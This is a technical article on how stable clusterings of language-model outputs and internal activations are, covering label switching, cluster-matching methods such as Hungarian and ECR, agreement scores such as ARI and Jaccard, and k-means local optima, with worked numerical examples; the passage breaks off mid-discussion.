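# Stability of clusterings of AI model behaviours and internal representations

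## What is clustered in an AI model, and what can change between runs?

Clustering, or cluster analysis, uses an algorithm to sort objects into groups without labelled examples. The aim is for members of a group to resemble each other more than they resemble anything outside it. Researchers who study AI systems have more material than anyone can read, so they cluster a chatbot's answers or the numbers inside a neural network. They may conclude from the groups that certain models think alike, or that two failures are of different kinds. These conclusions assume that repeating the analysis would produce the same groups.

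A run is one execution of an analysis, and stability is the degree to which repeated runs give the same grouping. Von Luxburg explained in *Clustering stability* (2010) that an algorithm should obtain similar results on several data sets from the same source. If the same group is numbered 1 in one run and 3 in another (label switching), the grouping has not changed. Stability is different from recovery, which is agreement with the true groups and which researchers can measure only where they know those groups.

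### Four kinds of object

Single outputs are the easiest objects to picture. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then reduced the lists to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. The plot showed two regions. Answers in the larger one likened time to a river, and answers in the smaller one likened it to a weaver.

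Researchers also form clusters from behaviours that recur across many outputs. *StereoTales* (2026) clusters ten languages by the harmful associations that language models produce in open-ended writing. For each language, it lists which of 236 associations at least one model produced significantly often, then groups languages whose lists overlap. French, Italian and Dutch fall in the same group.

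Then there are the model's internal representations. A transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers, every one of which adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector after layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

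where the attention modules move information between positions in the text and the MLPs transform it at each position. The numbers that appear in the network while it processes a text are its activations. They depend on context, so "bank" in a sentence about rivers and "bank" in a sentence about loans end up with different vectors. The starting vector, *h*₀, comes from a fixed table, and somewhat confusingly it also goes by the name of embedding. In *Clozing the Gap* (2026), researchers clustered that table for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and so divided its vocabulary into groups of tokens.

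Whole models can also be clustered. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) compared 25 language models by the reasoning each wrote out for 350 forecasting questions, and looked for families among them.

### How the algorithms form groups

In k-means the analyst chooses the number of groups, K, and the algorithm places K centres among the points, usually at random. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes. The quantity it tries to make small is the average squared distance between a point and its nearest centre:

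$$Q_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{k}\lVert X_i - c_k\rVert^2$$

It may stop at a grouping that is not the best available, a so-called local optimum.

A mixture model assumes that each observation comes from one of K component distributions, and fitting it means estimating the shape and weight of each component. Every point then has a probability of belonging to each component, and the analyst usually assigns it to the most probable one. Because the model assigns a likelihood to the data, analysts can compare values of K with a criterion such as BIC (the Bayesian information criterion), which rewards a good fit and penalizes every extra parameter. Plain k-means corresponds roughly to a mixture of round components of equal size.

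Hierarchical clustering doesn't require choosing K in advance. It usually starts with each object in its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. This produces a tree, which the analyst cuts at some height to get a grouping. Once clusters have several members, the analyst needs a rule for measuring the distance between them. *StereoTales* uses average linkage, which takes the mean distance between the members of two clusters.

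Density-based methods identify crowded regions separated by emptier space. HDBSCAN, the one used most often in work on language models, requires a minimum cluster size instead of a number of clusters, and it leaves points in sparse regions unassigned, as "noise". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) ran it on 2,150 time metaphors from 43 models. Jiang and colleagues had shared this data with them, and the set of models differed from the 25 in the original plot. HDBSCAN found five clusters and left 10.7% of the answers (about 230) unassigned.

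### Sparse autoencoders, which almost cluster

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, and this makes them poor units for analysis. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller-purpose network that researchers train to rewrite activations in better units. It learns a large dictionary of directions, *D*, and approximates each activation as

$$h \approx Dz$$

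where almost all the entries of *z* are zero. Training balances two demands, that the reconstruction be close to the original and that few entries be active. In a common variant, the TopK SAE, the second demand is a hard rule. As *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes it, the network picks a fixed number of vectors from the dictionary and adds them up with weights. Each direction, together with the inputs that activate it, is a feature. Researchers read those inputs to guess what the feature stands for, much as they would read the members of a cluster.

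*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) points out that k-means is a crude autoencoder: it replaces each point with the centre of its cluster, so the code for a point has a single active entry, which is always 1. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lets several entries be active and lets their sizes vary. With four features and two active at a time, there are six possible combinations. Each combination applies in its own region of the space but shares feature directions with other combinations. An SAE's features therefore do not form a partition, which would put every activation in exactly one group. One activation commonly has dozens of active features, and the inputs that activate one feature overlap with those of many others.

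The dictionary's width and column order both matter when comparing runs. The researcher sets the width, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes from the unknown number of features the model really has. The column order is arbitrary, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, so feature 512 in one SAE need not match feature 512 in another.

### Measuring agreement and measuring fit

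The usual score for comparing two clusterings of the same objects is the adjusted Rand index, or ARI. It works on pairs. Gates (2025), in *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity*, builds it from four counts: *A* is the number of pairs that the first clustering puts together, *B* the number that the second puts together, *T* the number that both put together, and *M* the number of all pairs. Then

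$$\text{ARI} = \frac{T - AB/M}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B) - AB/M}$$

The term *AB/M* is the expected value of *T* if the two clusterings were unrelated but kept their cluster sizes. Identical clusterings score 1, unrelated ones score about 0, and a negative score means less agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose one run divides six objects into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another moves object 3 to give {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Here *A* is 6, *B* is 7, *T* is 4 and *M* is 15, so chance alone would give 2.8 shared pairs and the ARI is 1.2/3.7, or 0.32. The unadjusted Rand index, which is the share of pairs on which the runs agree, would be 0.67, but chance alone would produce most of that agreement.

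The ARI can stay high even when a small cluster disappears, which matters for anyone looking for rare behaviour. It gives every pair of items equal weight, so large clusters dominate it, as Gates notes. Suppose one run sorts 1,000 outputs into two clusters of 490 and one of 20, and a second run splits the small cluster evenly between the two large ones. The ARI between the runs is still 0.96.

Jaccard similarity catches this, because it looks at one cluster at a time. It is the number of members two clusters share, divided by the number that belong to either:

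$$J(C, C') = \frac{|C \cap C'|}{|C \cup C'|}$$

The lost group of 20 shares ten members with a new group of 500, so their Jaccard index is 10/510, or 0.02. To score a whole clustering, researchers pair up the clusters of two runs and average the index over the pairs. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) uses this average to test whether clusters of tokens survive when someone rewrites a program without changing its meaning. A pair-counting version of the Jaccard index, *T*/(*A* + *B* − *T*), can give quite different numbers. For the six objects above, it is 0.44, while the cluster-by-cluster average is 0.71.

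The silhouette score does another job. For an object *i*, let *a*(*i*) be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and *b*(*i*) its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

An object at an average distance of 2 from its own group and 5 from the nearest other group has a silhouette score of 0.6. An object on the border scores about 0, and one that lies closer to the other group scores below 0. The average over all objects evaluates a single run, whereas ARI and Jaccard compare runs, or compare one run with known true groups to measure recovery. Sträng and Dinh (2025) show in *An upper bound on the silhouette evaluation metric for clustering* that the best score a data set allows is often far below 1, and they warn that clusters of very different widths can make the score misleading.

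A clustering can be fairly stable even when its clusters are weakly separated. In *Diverse by Reasoning*, two groups of models had a better silhouette score (0.334) than three (0.237), but the researchers set the two-group solution aside as trivial and kept three. To check those three, they resampled the 350 questions with replacement 500 times (the bootstrap), clustered the models again each time, and matched each original cluster to its most similar new one. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.767.

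### Five sources of variation

**The algorithm's random seed** is the easiest thing to change between runs. The seed initialises the random-number generator, so k-means starts from different centres when the seed changes. In *Clozing the Gap*, researchers ran k-means on GPT-2's token embeddings five times at each value of K. The ARI between runs stayed far above zero but fell as K grew. SAEs are also trained from a random seed, and Barez and colleagues describe their training as sensitive to initialisation.

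**The sample of data** can matter even where the seed does not. Von Luxburg considers an idealised k-means that always finds the best solution. If the data form four equal clusters at the corners of a square and the algorithm must find two groups, it may split the square horizontally for one sample and vertically for the next, because neither split is clearly better. To test for this kind of variation, analysts resample their data, take subsets, or add noise. The change must be large enough that agreement isn't guaranteed, but not so large that it destroys the structure they are looking for. *StereoTales* resampled its 236 associations 1,000 times. Its grouping of French, Italian and Dutch deserves much more trust than its pairing of Spanish and Portuguese, because the first reappeared exactly in 81.2% of the trees and the second in only 40.5%.

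**The analyst's choices** include the embedding, the algorithm, its settings and the number of clusters (K). HDBSCAN found five clusters in the 2,150 metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues got 42 or 44 from a mixture model, depending on how many dimensions of the embedding they kept, and a third method suggested four. The original plot had seemed to show two. When the researchers switched embedding models on a new set of answers from 15 newer models, their results stayed consistent.

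**The sampling of the model's answers** is a source of variation that older cluster analysis never had to deal with. Language models usually draw each token at random from a set of likely ones, so asking the same questions again gives different texts to cluster. When a language model also does the sorting, its decisions can vary too. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), two nominally identical runs of GPT-5.4 disagreed on whether to keep or discard 8.3% of 1,131 records, although the totals hardly differed. Grouping seems to be harder to repeat than such yes-or-no decisions. In *AgentGrad* (2026), a language model clustered the same set of items five times, and the groupings were well above chance agreement but far from identical, with an ARI between runs of 0.515 on one benchmark and 0.412 on another. Storing the model's replies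 and reusing them makes a rerun identical, as *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes, but this only shows that the software gives the same result from the same replies. *ForkSCOPE* also found that a model's name can come to refer to a newer version without the analyst changing anything.

**The training of the model itself** is the last source of variation and the most expensive to change, because the model must be trained again from scratch. Barez and colleagues list architecture, training data and the path optimisation takes as reasons why two networks can have different internal representations. Changing an SAE's seed does not test any of these, because the underlying model stays the same.

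A grouping can pass one of these tests and fail the next. *Cities cluster into growth regimes that propagate shocks* (2026), a study from outside AI, sorted urban areas into 17 groups by how they grow. When the researchers redrew the sample of urban areas 100 times, 11 of the 17 groups were stable, with an average Jaccard similarity above 0.70. Only four were stable when the researchers changed the clustering method.

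The same thing can happen inside an AI pipeline. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about customer feedback using a taxonomy, a fixed list of categories. Fixing the list made the answers more consistent between runs. But someone has to build the list first, and the paper leaves open whether rebuilding it would produce the same categories.

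## How can clusters be matched between runs when their labels are arbitrary?

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so to check whether a cluster reappears in a new run, an analyst first has to decide which new cluster corresponds to it. Different matching methods can give different answers.

### Why renumbering changes nothing

The likelihood of a mixture model with K components is

$$L(w,\theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, f(x_i \mid \theta_k)$$

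where *w*ₖ is the weight of component *k* and *θ*ₖ holds its parameters, such as its mean and spread. For each observation the formula adds up K terms, and the order of the terms makes no difference to a sum. If components 1 and 2 swap numbers, taking their weights and parameters with them, *L* stays exactly the same. There are K! ways to number K components (K × (K − 1) × … × 1), so every solution has K! equally good copies. That is 2 copies for two components, 24 for four and 362,880 for nine. The 42-cluster model that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to metaphors about time has about 10⁵¹. More data won't remove the copies, and the algebra is the same whether the model describes fish or the preferences of language models.

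The copies can make averages meaningless. Bayesian analysts usually fit mixtures by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which produces thousands of draws, each a full set of plausible parameter values and memberships. If their prior assumptions treat all components alike, the posterior distribution (the probability of the parameters given the data) has the same K! copies, and the draws can move from one copy to another. Suppose two components have means of 0 and 10, and half of the draws list them as (0, 10) and the other half as (10, 0). The average is (5, 5), which describes neither component. Averaging the memberships also fails, because it gives every object a probability of 1/2 for each component.

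In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem*, Jasra, Holmes and Stephens (2005) show this with measurements of 1,000 crabs that may belong to two subspecies. With the labels mixed, the two estimated means were identical and the membership probabilities were all close to 1/2, although the draws clearly contained two different means. Separate runs of a clustering algorithm have the same problem. In *Improved model-based clustering performance using Bayesian initialization averaging*, O'Hagan and White (2015) average the membership tables from many short runs to get a good starting point for a longer one. They note that without matching, the average gives every object roughly equal membership in every group.

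Still, analysts want an MCMC sampler to switch labels, because switching shows that it can move between solutions. Jasra and colleagues ran a Gibbs sampler, a common type, for 150,000 iterations on data from four well-separated components. It found all four means but stayed in one of the 24 equivalent labellings throughout. A sampler that can't move between equivalent solutions may also miss a truly different one, which relabelling can't recover.

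### Sorting the components

The simplest remedy is an ordering constraint. The analyst picks one parameter, such as the mean, and renumbers the components of every draw in increasing order of that parameter. The draw (10, 0) becomes (0, 10), and the averages are 0 and 10 again. *A Bayesian Framework for Latent Compliance Modeling in Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) sorts two groups this way, using a coordinate on which they were clearly separated.

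Sorting fails when components overlap on the chosen parameter. If two components both have a mean near 5 but very different spreads, sorting by the mean numbers them more or less at random. Jasra and colleagues fitted six components to the velocities of 82 galaxies and compared sorting by the mean with a relabelling algorithm that uses memberships. These are the estimated means, in thousands of kilometres per second:

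| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by mean | 8.07 | 16.46 | 19.90 | 22.21 | 25.62 | 34.84 |
| Relabelled by membership | 9.71 | 19.01 | 19.88 | 22.71 | 22.86 | 32.92 |

The relabelling algorithm estimated almost the same mean for two components, 22.71 and 22.86. Sorting moved the estimates further apart, to 22.21 and 25.62, because in each draw it gave the lower-numbered label to the component with the smaller mean.

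Matching methods can be checked on simulated data, where the true groups are known. In the paper describing the *label.switching* software package, Papastamoulis (2015) compared eight methods on 100 two-dimensional points from four components. Sorting the components by the first coordinate of their means put 83% of the points in their true group. The other methods all produced the same grouping, which was right for 94% of the points and agreed with the sorted grouping on 88%. Sorting by a different combination of the two coordinates matched the other methods exactly, so the lower accuracy came from the choice of sorting parameter. Jasra and colleagues consider it almost impossible to find a suitable parameter when there are many dimensions.

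The choice of method doesn't always matter. Papastamoulis clustered 256 fish by length and found that sorting agreed with every other method on at least 99.6% of them. The choice mattered a good deal for 240 counts of a fetal lamb's movements, which Papastamoulis modelled with four hidden states. Six of the eight methods left one state empty, which suggests that the model had one state too many. Sorting put 21 observations in that state, so an analyst who used only sorting would have reported a fourth group that most of the other methods did not find.

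### Relabelling by membership

Matthew Stephens (2000), in *Dealing with label switching in mixture models*, warned that averaging over draws often leads to "nonsensical answers", and proposed matching them by who belongs to which group. Each draw comes with a table that gives the probability *p*ᵢₖ that object *i* belongs to component *k*. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Average the tables of all draws, using the numbering they came with. Call the result *Q*, with entries *q*ᵢₖ.
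2. For each draw, find the renumbering that brings its table closest to *Q*. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_{i}\sum_{k} p_{ik}\log(p_{ik}/q_{ik})$, which is zero when the two tables are identical.
3. Average the renumbered tables to get a new *Q*, and repeat until the total distance stops falling.

Like k-means, the algorithm may stop at a local optimum, so Jasra and colleagues advise running it from several starting points. It also has to store every table, which comes to 12.8 million numbers for 10,000 draws from a five-component model of the fish data.

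Matching to a pivot is faster. Papastamoulis and Iliopoulos, in *An artificial allocations based solution to the label switching problem*, call two lists of labels equivalent if renumbering turns one into the other, as with 1, 1, 2, 3 and 2, 2, 1, 3. Their "equivalence classes representatives" (ECR) algorithm takes one good draw as the pivot, usually the one with the highest posterior probability. It then renumbers every other draw to agree with the pivot on as many objects as possible. If the pivot is 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and a draw is 3, 3, 1, 2, 2, the best renumbering turns it into 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, which agrees with the pivot on four of the five objects. On 15,000 draws of 280 points with nine components, Papastamoulis timed ECR at 9 seconds and Stephens's method at 431. ECR is still used, for instance in *Salient Bayesian Clustering for Proportional Data via a Multivariate Beta Mixture Model*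 (2026).

A lot depends on the pivot. Jasra and colleagues criticise a related method that matches parameters, rather than memberships, to a single best draw, because that draw leaves out less probable solutions. If the data support two distinct groupings, draws from one will get labels made for the other. Papastamoulis and Iliopoulos reply that relabelling makes such solutions easier to find, because an analyst can then cluster the relabelled draws, provided the sampler visited those solutions. A later version of ECR starts from a random pivot and repeatedly replaces it with the clustering that gives each object its most common label, but Papastamoulis notes that the final pivot may not be a good one.

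Renumbering the groups may not be enough if other quantities are defined relative to one of them. In *Bayesian Latent Class Regression and Variable Selection* (2025), every coefficient measures a difference from a baseline group, whose own coefficient is zero. After relabelling, the zero can belong to a different group in each draw. The paper therefore subtracts the new baseline group's coefficient from all the others in each draw.

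### Finding the best pairing

Trying every renumbering to find the best one soon becomes impractical. With nine components and 15,000 draws there are 5.4 billion orderings to check, and Papastamoulis dropped the two methods that work this way. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one pairing without trying every possibility. It starts from a table of similarities between the clusters of two runs, often the number of members they share, and picks one cell in each row and column so that the total is as large as possible. *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (Fränti, 2026) reports that the running time grows with the cube of the number of clusters.

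Take two runs that each divide the same 100 objects into two clusters, with these overlaps:

| | Run B, cluster 1 | Run B, cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Run A, cluster 1 | 35 | 30 |
| Run A, cluster 2 | 30 | 5 |

A greedy method takes the largest cell, 35, which leaves only the 5, for a total of 40. Hungarian matching pairs the clusters crosswise, for a total of 60. A third method matches each cluster in run A to its most similar cluster in run B, which here matches both to the same cluster. O'Hagan and White consider this loss of one-to-one correspondence a more serious drawback than a greedy method's risk of missing the best pairing.

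The best pairing can still be poor. These two runs have an ARI of 0.02, yet the matched clusters share 60% of the objects. With two clusters in each run, the better of the two possible pairings always scores at least 50%. Hungarian matching also pairs every cluster when both runs have the same number of clusters, however little the paired clusters have in common. A matched score should therefore be reported with the score expected by chance.

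Counting shared members works only if the runs contain the same objects. *Variational Consensus Monte Carlo for Bayesian Mixture* (2026) fits a mixture separately to different parts of a data set and can match the clusters whose estimated distributions are closest. *ERICA* (2026), a method for testing whether clusters replicate, holds out some of the data in each round and gives every new cluster the number of the nearest reference centre. In its own illustration, one cluster mistakenly gets the number 2, although 1 would have been a better match.

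### Sampling only one copy

These methods all repair the labels afterwards. *Folded Transport MCMC* (Hu, 2026) instead removes the relabelled copies of each solution before sampling, by keeping the sampler in the region where the components are in order of increasing mean. This region holds exactly one copy of each solution, and multiplying the posterior density there by K!, where K is the number of components, makes it integrate to 1 again. A neural network trained on earlier draws proposes new ones, and an accept-or-reject step corrects for the network's errors.

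Hu tested the method on 500 observations from three components with means 0, 3 and 6. A sampler that worked in the full space accepted almost no proposals and so explored almost none of it. Sorting its draws afterwards still gave means of −0.16, 2.99 and 5.99, because each of the six copies contains the right values. The folded sampler accepted 96% of its proposals and gave very similar means. It also provided a usable convergence check, a score between 0 and 1 that was 0.88 for the folded sampler and practically zero for the full-space sampler. The main benefit in this test was therefore being able to tell whether to trust the run.

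Because sorting defines the region, the method has some of the same weaknesses as ordering constraints. It works best when the boundary of the region, where two components have equal means, runs through values of low probability. In a test where the boundary cut through a dense area, one measure of the mismatch between proposals and target nearly doubled, from 30.7 to 58.4. For three closely spaced vibration frequencies of a tall building in a typhoon, the convergence score was only 0.0018. The method also requires exact symmetry, which prior knowledge about one particular component would break. It sums over all K! orderings, which Hu says takes little computation for up to five components (120 orderings). For more components, Hu suggests approximating the sum.

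### Comparing runs without labels

Some questions can be answered without matching labels. The ARI counts pairs of objects, so the names of the groups don't affect it. For example, the lists 1, 1, 2, 3 and 2, 2, 1, 3 both put the first two objects together and keep every other pair apart. Group names don't affect the co-clustering matrix either, because it records the share of runs that put each pair together. Averaging over runs is therefore not a problem for this matrix. In the example with means 0 and 10, two objects near 0 share a group in practically every draw, whichever number the group has.

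*Fast sampling and model selection for Bayesian mixture models* (2025) recommends letting the labels switch freely and building a consensus grouping from all the draws at the end. It argues that algorithms that prohibit switching give biased estimates when the data leave the grouping very uncertain.

Comparing pairs, however, doesn't show what the average member of "cluster 3" looks like, or whether cluster 3 is the one that vanished. Fränti also finds most of these scores hard to interpret. Normalised mutual information, another measure that ignores labels, was 0.96 out of 1 for a clustering in which 18 of 100 clusters were in the wrong place. Fränti prefers to count the misplaced clusters, which again requires matching clusters.

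### When the matching rule creates the disagreement

A bad match can make two similar runs look like opposites. *Predictive Multiplicity in Cell-Fate Assignment* (Bhupatiraju, 2026) studied software that predicts from gene activity which of two mature types a developing cell will become. The software numbers the two fates arbitrarily, so "fate 0" under one configuration may be "fate 1" under another. Bhupatiraju first aligned each configuration with a baseline by choosing the numbering that gave the smallest average difference in probabilities, but this falsely reversed the labels in nine configurations.

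This happened because some configurations gave probabilities much closer to 0 and 1 than others did. For example, suppose the baseline gives 96 cells a probability of 0.51 for fate 0, and a more extreme configuration gives them 1.00. Four more cells have 0.99 in the baseline and 0 in the other configuration. The average difference is 0.51 with the correct numbering and 0.49 with the numbers reversed, so the rule picks the reversed numbering, even though the two configurations agree on the likelier fate of 96 of the 100 cells.

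Bhupatiraju then chose the numbering under which the most cells kept the same most likely fate. Correct alignments now scored 96–100% and reversed ones 0–4%. The study's main result was the share of cells whose predicted fate depends on the configuration, which was 3.8% across 24 configurations of the first algorithm. A single reversed configuration would have raised this share to nearly 100%. Any unsupervised split into two groups carries this risk, including a search for a "truth direction" in a language model's activations, because the direction's sign is arbitrary.

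The better rule still underestimates disagreement, as Bhupatiraju points out, because it always picks the numbering most similar to the baseline. This bias hardly matters with agreement near 100%, but if the two numberings had scored 55% and 45%, choosing the higher one would have been little better than guessing.

### When the runs have different numbers of clusters

One-to-one matching assumes that every cluster has a counterpart. Suppose one run divides 100 answers into clusters of 80 and 20, and a second run splits the 80 into 45 and 35. One-to-one matching pairs the 80 with the 45 and counts the other 35 answers as unmatched, for a score of 65%. Many-to-one matching matches both pieces to the cluster of 80, for a score of 100%. The ARI between the two runs is 0.42. Fränti gives an example with ten points that scores 50% under one-to-one matching, and 75% when each cluster is matched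 to its best counterpart and the scores from the two directions are averaged.

The right matching rule depends on whether splitting or merging clusters counts as a change. If two kinds of failure merge in a second run, many-to-one matching from the first run to the second hides the merge. Many-to-one matching also gives a perfect score to a run that puts every object in its own cluster when that run's clusters are matched to those of any other run.

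There are several ways to deal with the leftover clusters:

- **Add empty clusters** to the smaller run until the numbers are equal, then pair them off. Fränti describes this for a standard accuracy score. The extra clusters count as errors.
- **Merge** the groups that map to the same reference group. O'Hagan and White tried this when averaging runs with different numbers of groups, but found no data set where including the larger models helped.
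- **Keep only the draws with the most probable number of clusters**, as in *Hierarchical Bayesian model updating using Dirichlet process mixtures for structural damage localization* (2025). This makes relabelling possible but leaves out the uncertainty about the number.
- **Let a cluster match none, one or several others**, with a penalty for leaving it unmatched. *An Algorithmic Pipeline for Analyzing Multi-parametric Flow Cytometry Data* (2015) does this for groups of blood cells, which can be missing from one sample or split in another. The researcher has to choose the penalty, and a higher one leaves fewer clusters unmatched.

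The last option is useful for finding out what happened to a particular group, because it explicitly records splits and disappearances. Plain Hungarian matching can't record them, so *Adaptive Evolutionary Clustering* (2011), which uses it to follow clusters over time, does not address splits and mergers.

With many runs, the matching can itself become unstable. *K-means and Cluster Models for Cancer Signatures* (2017) pools the clusters from all its runs and uses k-means to decide which belong together. It drops any of the K final clusters that turn out empty, and the number left can change from one repetition of the procedure to the next.

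## Why do repeated runs reach different groupings?

Two runs on the same data can produce the same groups but number them differently, which relabelling fixes. They can also group the objects differently, and those differences remain after any relabelling.

### Two solutions for four points

Suppose k-means has to split four points into two clusters, and the points are the corners of a rectangle 1.2 wide and 1 high. If it pairs the two left corners and the two right corners, each centre lies halfway up a side, 0.5 from both of its points, so the total squared distance is 4 × 0.5² = 1.00. If it pairs the top corners and the bottom corners instead, each centre is 0.6 from its points and the total is 4 × 0.6² = 1.44.

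The left-right split is clearly better, but k-means can't reach it from the other one. With the centres in the middle of the top and bottom edges, the top left corner is 0.6 from the top centre and 1.17 from the bottom centre, so it stays in the top cluster. The same goes for the other three corners. No point moves, so the centres don't move either, and the algorithm stops. Both splits are fixed points in this sense. (Splitting off a single corner is a fixed point too, at a cost of 1.63.)

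No pair of points is grouped together in both splits. Each split groups two of the six possible pairs, so chance would give 2 × 2/6 = 0.67 shared pairs on average, and the ARI is (0 − 0.67)/(2 − 0.67) = −0.5.

The starting centres decide which split a run returns. Suppose the algorithm starts from two of the four points, chosen at random. Of the six possible pairs, the two left corners and the two right corners lead to the top-bottom split, and the other four pairs lead to the left-right split. A third of runs therefore end at the worse, top-bottom split, and two runs disagree with probability 4/9. k-means++, a popular starting rule, chooses the first centre at random and then chooses each other point with probability proportional to its squared distance from the first. This lowers the share of bad runs to about 20%.

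A local optimum can be much worse than this one. If the rectangle is 10 wide, the squared distances from the points to their cluster centres add up to 100 for the top-bottom split and still 1.00 for the left-right split. A plain random start nevertheless ends at the top-bottom split as often as before.

### Moving boundaries and jumps

Von Luxburg distinguishes two sources of instability in k-means, "jittering" and "jumping". In jittering, the solution stays essentially the same, but its boundaries shift a little and points near them change clusters. This happens mainly because each new data sample moves the centres slightly. In jumping, the algorithm ends at a different local optimum, as with the rectangle, mainly because it started from different centres.

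Jittering fades as the sample grows. Let Instab(*K*, *n*) be the expected share of points on which the clusterings of two samples of size *n* disagree, after the best matching of labels. For an idealised k-means with a single best solution,

$$\sqrt{n}\cdot\text{Instab}(K,n)\;\to\;\sum_{i<j}\int_{B_{ij}}\frac{V_{ij}}{\lVert c_i-c_j\rVert}\,p(x)\,dx$$

where *B*ᵢⱼ is the boundary between clusters *i* and *j*, *p* is the density of the data, and *V*ᵢⱼ describes how much the boundary fluctuates. Because of the factor √*n*, four times as much data roughly halves the disagreement. The integral is large when a boundary runs through a crowded region or when two centres are close together. Both tend to happen when K is too large, because the algorithm then has to cut a real cluster in two.

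More data doesn't prevent jumping. When the clusters are well separated and each has at least one starting centre, centres tend to stay in the clusters where they start, so the result depends on how many centres each cluster starts with. Von Luxburg reports a proof of this for two well-separated clusters on a line, with unlimited data. With K = 2 and one starting centre in each cluster, k-means practically always finds both clusters. With K = 3, about half of the runs split the first cluster and half split the second. If the clusters are the same size and each split is even, two runs that split different clusters have an ARI of only about 0.47.

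There is no such rule for when K is too small. Von Luxburg gives an example with K = 2 and three clusters, at the bottom left, top left and top right. When the clusters are equally large, k-means nearly always merges the two at the top. When the top right cluster holds 60% of the data, it sometimes merges the two on the left instead. The spread within the three clusters contributes the same amount to the average squared distance either way. With equal clusters, merging the top pair adds 16.7 to this and merging the left pair adds 32.7. With unequal clusters, the increases are 15.0 and 19.6, so the two solutions are much closer in quality.

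Von Luxburg suspects that jumping matters more than jittering, because two local optima usually differ more than two versions of one solution. Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues (2020) take the opposite view in *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off*. They point out that practitioners usually initialise k-means with k-means++, run it many times and keep the best result. Mourer and colleagues seldom saw jumps with this procedure, even when K was too large. Resampling a large data set also barely changed the clustering, whether K was right or wrong, so they add random noise to the points instead of resampling.

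The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a run. Repeated runs should show jumps if each is a single k-means start, but mostly jittering if each keeps the best of many starts. Even a careful starting rule becomes more likely to miss a cluster as the number of clusters grows, so von Luxburg limits the conclusions to data with around 10 clusters rather than 100.

### What the wrong solutions look like

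K-means can get stuck in a local optimum even when the clusters are well separated. In *Structures of Spurious Local Minima in k-means* (2020), Qian, Zhang and Chen study three equally large clusters on a line, centred at −2, 0 and 2. If each cluster extends 0.3 to either side, k-means can stop with two centres in the cluster at −2 and the third at 1, halfway between the other two clusters. The average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre is then 0.69, compared with 0.03 for the correct solution.

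They prove that when the clusters are far enough apart, in essentially every wrong local optimum some true clusters share one centre, others have several, and the rest are correct. If one run splits a group of chatbot failures and merges two others, while a second run does the reverse, local optima are a likely explanation. But the proof assumes the correct K and round clusters of equal size, and clusters of text embeddings may be neither round nor equal in size.

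Mixture models have the same problem. The usual way to fit them is expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating each point's membership probabilities and re-estimating the components. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, proved that the probability that EM ends at a bad solution from a random start approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of components grows. This holds even with infinite data and equally large, well-separated, round components.

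Random starting centres are less likely to cover every cluster as the number of clusters grows. If an algorithm picks K starting centres at random from K equally large clusters, the chance that each cluster gets exactly one is K!/K^K. That is 22% for three clusters, 3.8% for five and 0.04% for ten. The algorithm can recover from some bad starts, so these are not its exact success rates.

The starting grouping matters much less when the data has only two clusters. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and Its Variants* (Lu and Zhou, 2016) shows this for the standard k-means algorithm on two round, equally spread clusters. If the clusters are far enough apart, the algorithm can start from a grouping only slightly better than guessing and reach a very low error rate within about 3 log *n* rounds, which is 28 for 10,000 points. The rectangle has a bad local optimum despite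 K = 2 because its corners are really four groups.

### Looking for other solutions

The easiest check is to restart the algorithm many times and compare the final values of the objective function. Ten random starts on the rectangle all miss the left-right split with probability (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. Harder problems need many more starts. If only 5% of starts lead to the best solution, it takes 59 starts to have a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

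If the runs differ clearly in their k-means objective, the analyst can discard those with higher values. If the values are nearly equal but the groupings differ, the data give no clear reason to prefer either one. On a rectangle 1.01 wide, for example, the two splits have values of 1.00 and 1.02, and a small measurement error could reverse their order, but the ARI between them is still −0.5. Keeping only the run with the lowest value would hide this disagreement. Values are comparable only between runs on the same data with the same K, and Lu and Zhou warn that when clusters overlap, a low value doesn't guarantee that most points are in the right group.

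Counting how many runs reach each solution is an unreliable way to choose between solutions. In *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020) drew 30 points from a mixture with two thirds of its weight at 5 and one third at −5. They fitted a model that was given the weights but not the means, using eight MCMC chains (separate runs of the sampler). Four chains got stuck in a solution with the means swapped.

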